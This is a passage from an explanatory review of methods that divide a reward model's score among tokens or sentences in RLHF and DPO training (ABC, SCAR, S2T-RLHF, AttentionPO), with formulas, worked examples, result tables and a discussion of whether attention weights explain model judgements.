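Chan and colleagues' own method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), divides the score unequally, using numbers that the reward model has already calculated. To produce the score, the transformer compares the final token's query with the keys of all the tokens, which gives each token an attention weight. ABC takes these weights from the last layer, averages them over the attention heads and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. The reward for token t, leaving out the drift penalty, is

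$$r_t = c\,\alpha_t\, r(x,y) + \begin{cases} (1-c)\, r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here αₜ is the token's attention weight, and c, between 0 and 1, is the share of the score to spread out. In this invented example, a five-token review has a score of 4:

| | The | plot | was | gripping | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1 |
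| Standard reward (c = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Half spread out (c = 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4 |
| All spread out (c = 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 |

The total is always 4, so the ranking of complete responses and the best possible policy stay the same. Preference Transformer doesn't guarantee this, because it drops its weights before the agent trains.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If a review that praises the plot and mocks the acting scores 1, the words mocking the acting also get a positive reward. Hindsight PRIOR has the same weakness. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but note that such mixed responses tend to score near zero and so have little effect on training.

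The table shows the average reward during training on three tasks:

| Task | Single final score | Equal split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention clearly helped with film reviews, where ABC reached standard training's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the differences are within the margin of error. In dialogue, the equal split accounts for about six-sevenths of ABC's gain, so most of the benefit came from rewarding every token, not from attention. An automated judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those from standard training 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues don't report the same test for the equal split.

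### SCAR: blanking out parts of the response

In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to using attention to assign credit for three reasons: attention was not designed to measure contributions, the last layer misses work done in earlier layers, and the weights can't be negative. In their example, ABC gave much of the reward for a film review to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words.

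SCAR uses Shapley values instead, which come from the theory of cooperative games. They divide a joint result among the players according to how much each one adds, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are pieces of the response, and the value v(S) of a set of pieces S is the reward model's score when all the other pieces are blank. With N pieces, piece i receives

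$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose a response has two pieces, "not" and "good". Blank text scores 0, "not" alone scores −1, "good" alone scores 3 and "not good" scores −2. Adding "not" first changes the score by −1, and adding it second changes the score from 3 to −2, or by −5, so its average change is −3. "Good" changes the score by 3 if it is added first and by −1 if it is added second, so its average change is 1. These averages are the two words' rewards, and they sum to −2, the score of the full response. ABC would give both words a negative reward.

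The number of possible sets doubles with each added piece and passes a million at 20 pieces. Cao and colleagues therefore use whole phrases or sentences as pieces in longer responses. They also use an approximation that treats distant groups of pieces as all present or all blank, so the computation grows only with the square of the number of pieces.

On film reviews, SCAR reached a reward of 9.27, compared with 6.86 for a single final score and 7.73 for an equal split. In dialogue, SCAR reached 7.31, the single score 6.93 and the equal split 6.17. The equal split therefore did better than the single score on film reviews but worse in dialogue. Chan and colleagues found the opposite on the same two tasks, so the value of an equal split seems to depend on details of the training setup. Automated judges preferred SCAR's summaries to ABC's 60% of the time and its dialogue responses 55% of the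 time.

SCAR assumes that the reward model gives sensible scores to text with pieces missing, but the model was trained on people's comparisons of complete responses. PAWS was meant to remove a similar mismatch between training and use. The extra scoring is also slow. SCAR gained less reward per hour of computing than ABC when the pieces were single tokens, but more when they were phrases.

### S2T-RLHF: sentences first, then tokens

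In S2T-RLHF (July 2026), Chen and colleagues doubt that dividing the score more finely is always better. A reward model's score is a noisy estimate of what people think, and people tend to judge claims and sentences rather than tokens. Dividing the score very finely can concentrate the noise on a few words. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each sentence.

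To find out how much a sentence matters, the program deletes one word from it, in up to three different ways. It records how much each deletion changes the score and the sentence's embedding. A regression on these changes gives an influence vector, vᵢ, which describes the changes in meaning that affect the score most. The program then looks for positive coefficients βᵢ that satisfy

$$u_i = \sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)\,\beta_j, \qquad u_i\,\beta_i = 1$$

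and gives each sentence a share of the score in proportion to uᵢ. The rule comes from Nash bargaining, a theory of how parties divide a shared gain, and keeps any sentence from being left with almost nothing. For example, take two sentences whose influence vectors are at right angles and have lengths of 2 and 1. The coefficients are 0.5 and 1, which makes u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1, so a score of 6 becomes 4 for the first sentence and 2 for the second.

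Unlike SCAR, S2T-RLHF can't penalise a bad sentence in a good answer, because all its shares are positive. In the example, the first sentence gets more reward because the score is more sensitive to its wording, but the score could also be more sensitive to the wording of a harmful sentence.

For the second stage, a small network that trains alongside the language model gives every token a share of its sentence's reward. Multiplying this by the sentence's share gives the token's weight wₜ. In the actual training program, the weights adjust PPO's advantage for the whole response, A, which is the score minus a baseline:

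$$A_t = A\,\bigl[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t / \bar w)\bigr]$$

w̄ is the average weight, and clip limits the ratio. If λ is 0.5, a token with three times the average weight gets twice the normal advantage before any clipping, and a token with almost no weight gets about half the normal advantage.

The main experiments trained Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion weights, on comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. Two automated judges compared its responses with those of models trained with other methods. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

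| S2T-RLHF against | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Single final score | 53 / 37 | 51 / 40 |
| ABC | 52 / 38 | 49 / 44 |
| SCAR | 48 / 43 | 46 / 44 |

S2T-RLHF clearly outperforms standard training, but its lead over SCAR is small. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, SCAR won 50% to 44% when scored by the reward model.

The main claim is that S2T-RLHF makes training more stable. Over the first 1,000 training steps, its training objective changed by an average of 0.0010 from one measurement to the next, compared with 0.0113 for standard training. Over the last 1,000 steps, the averages were much closer, at 0.0072 and 0.0111, and S2T-RLHF had by then drifted further from the original model than standard training had. Chen and colleagues also show a run with about three times the usual learning rate, in which the rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero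 for much of training while S2T-RLHF's did not. They would expect this if dividing the score finely amplifies noise, but it is a single illustrative run.

Each training step took 21 seconds, compared with 12 for standard training and 27 for SCAR. Nearly all of the extra time over standard training went on scoring the responses with deleted words. When the researchers skipped this scoring and gave every sentence an equal share, the win rate against standard training fell only from 53.3% to 51.4%, although the objective became less steady. The scoring therefore does more for stability than for the quality of the responses.

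### Token-weighted preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model:

$$S(y) = \beta \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

The scores of two responses then go into the Bradley-Terry formula. As in Christiano et al. (2017), each score is an unweighted sum of rewards, but here each token's reward is its log-ratio.

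Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, published in May 2026, add importance weights to this sum:

$$S(y) = \beta\,|y| \sum_t a_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

The weights aₜ sum to 1. Multiplying by |y|, the number of tokens, makes the average weight 1, so equal weights give ordinary DPO. If three tokens have log-ratios of 0.1, 0.5 and 0, the unweighted sum is 0.6. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the weighted total is 3 × 0.37, or 1.11. The language model is also the scorer, so the weights directly affect how much it learns from each token.

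In the version Huang and colleagues call AttentionPO, the weights come from the original model, before training. The model is given both responses, without the label, and prompted to answer in one token which is better. Each token's weight is the attention it receives from that answer in the last layer. The process is repeated with the responses in the opposite order, and the results are averaged. The first token's weight is then set to the average weight, because transformers put a lot of attention on the first token whatever it is.

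Most of the tokens with the highest average weights were words such as "Yes", "No" and "True", or the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't". In one of the two models, responses averaged about 270 tokens, and the heaviest token in a response typically had 12% of the weight.

The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, each with 8 billion parameters. One had only learned to imitate example conversations, and the other was Meta's finished assistant. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results are win rates in percent against versions of GPT-4, with a correction for response length in AlpacaEval. MT-Bench results are scores out of 10. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

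| Model and test | Before | DPO | SimPO | AttentionPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, AlpacaEval | 9.2 | 22.9 | 32.3 | 21.6 |
| Imitation only, MT-Bench | 5.47 | 6.54 | 6.13 | 6.52 |
| Imitation only, Arena-Hard | 9.9 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 49.7 |
| Assistant, AlpacaEval | 33.6 | 49.0 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Assistant, MT-Bench | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.51 | 7.19 |
| Assistant, Arena-Hard | 37.6 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 52.1 |

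AttentionPO has the best average rank of the 13 training methods in the paper, but it beat ordinary DPO on only three of these six tests. The three gains were large and the three losses small, so the weights probably help, though not reliably.

None of the preferences came directly from people. GPT-4 graded the responses for the first model, and a separate reward model scored those for the second. AttentionPO needs no reward model during training, but one helped produce the second model's data.

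The researchers also asked the model to state in words how important each part of a response was. It often failed to reproduce the text correctly, which left only about 10,000 usable pairs out of 60,000. Training on these pairs, with more passes over the data, still gave 58.0 on AlpacaEval, 6.89 on MT-Bench and 61.4 on Arena-Hard. Attention takes much less computation to extract, but these results suggest that it isn't uniquely good at identifying important tokens.

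### Is attention an explanation?

ABC and AttentionPO both treat attention as a measure of what mattered to a judgement. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this idea in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights often disagreed with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. If two different sets of weights lead to the same answer, it is hard to say that either set explains it. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), Jain and Wallace used a simple recurrent network, so their results don't automatically apply to large transformers.

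Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the rest of the network, although a trained network computes its attention weights and its other outputs from the same parameters. The alternative weights might therefore be ones that no trained model would produce. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with them. It tests its own model, which predicts the laws that apply to a legal case, by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the predictions change.

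This kind of removal test is more informative than looking at the weights. Serrano and Smith used one in 2019, removing words in order of importance to see how soon a model's decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that multiplying attention by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone. The same paper distinguishes a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model relied on. The weight spikes in Kim and colleagues' robot clips are plausible, but the examples don't establish that the spikes are faithful.

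Preference Transformer partly answers the objection. Its importance weights multiply the step rewards directly, so they set exactly how much each step reward counts toward the segment's score. But each step reward also depends on earlier steps, so a high weight on one step may give credit to something before it. The problem is bigger in a language model with dozens of layers, where the vector for a full stop can summarise the whole sentence. That may be why ABC gave so much reward to punctuation.

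Huang and colleagues avoid the dispute by not assuming that attention explains anything. Their results suggest that faithfulness and usefulness for training are different properties. They tried attention rollout, which combines attention from all the layers. Earlier research had found that rollout matched word importance better than raw attention, but it lowered AttentionPO's AlpacaEval score from 60.8 to 54.8. Even a perfectly faithful account of a reward model, whether from attention or Shapley values, describes what the model responded to, which may not be what mattered to the people who made the comparisons.

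### What developers use now

Giving each response a single score was still the standard method in research papers from 2025 and 2026. Cao and colleagues describe it as the typical setup, and Chen and colleagues, in July 2026, call it standard and treat finer rewards as a research alternative. These descriptions are weak evidence about the largest commercial models, whose developers may use unpublished methods. The experiments with ABC, SCAR, S2T-RLHF and AttentionPO used language models with at most 9 billion weights.

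Denser signals make the most sense where someone can check the intermediate steps. In process supervision, people or programs judge each step of a solution separately, which avoids dividing a final score but requires much more detailed feedback. Chen and colleagues suggest this, or an automatic checker, for mathematical proofs and computer code, because a sentence in a proof may be correct only if the earlier ones are. A checker that looks only at the final answer still gives one score for the whole response, and SCAR can't easily divide it, because a solution with parts missing may get no meaningful score.
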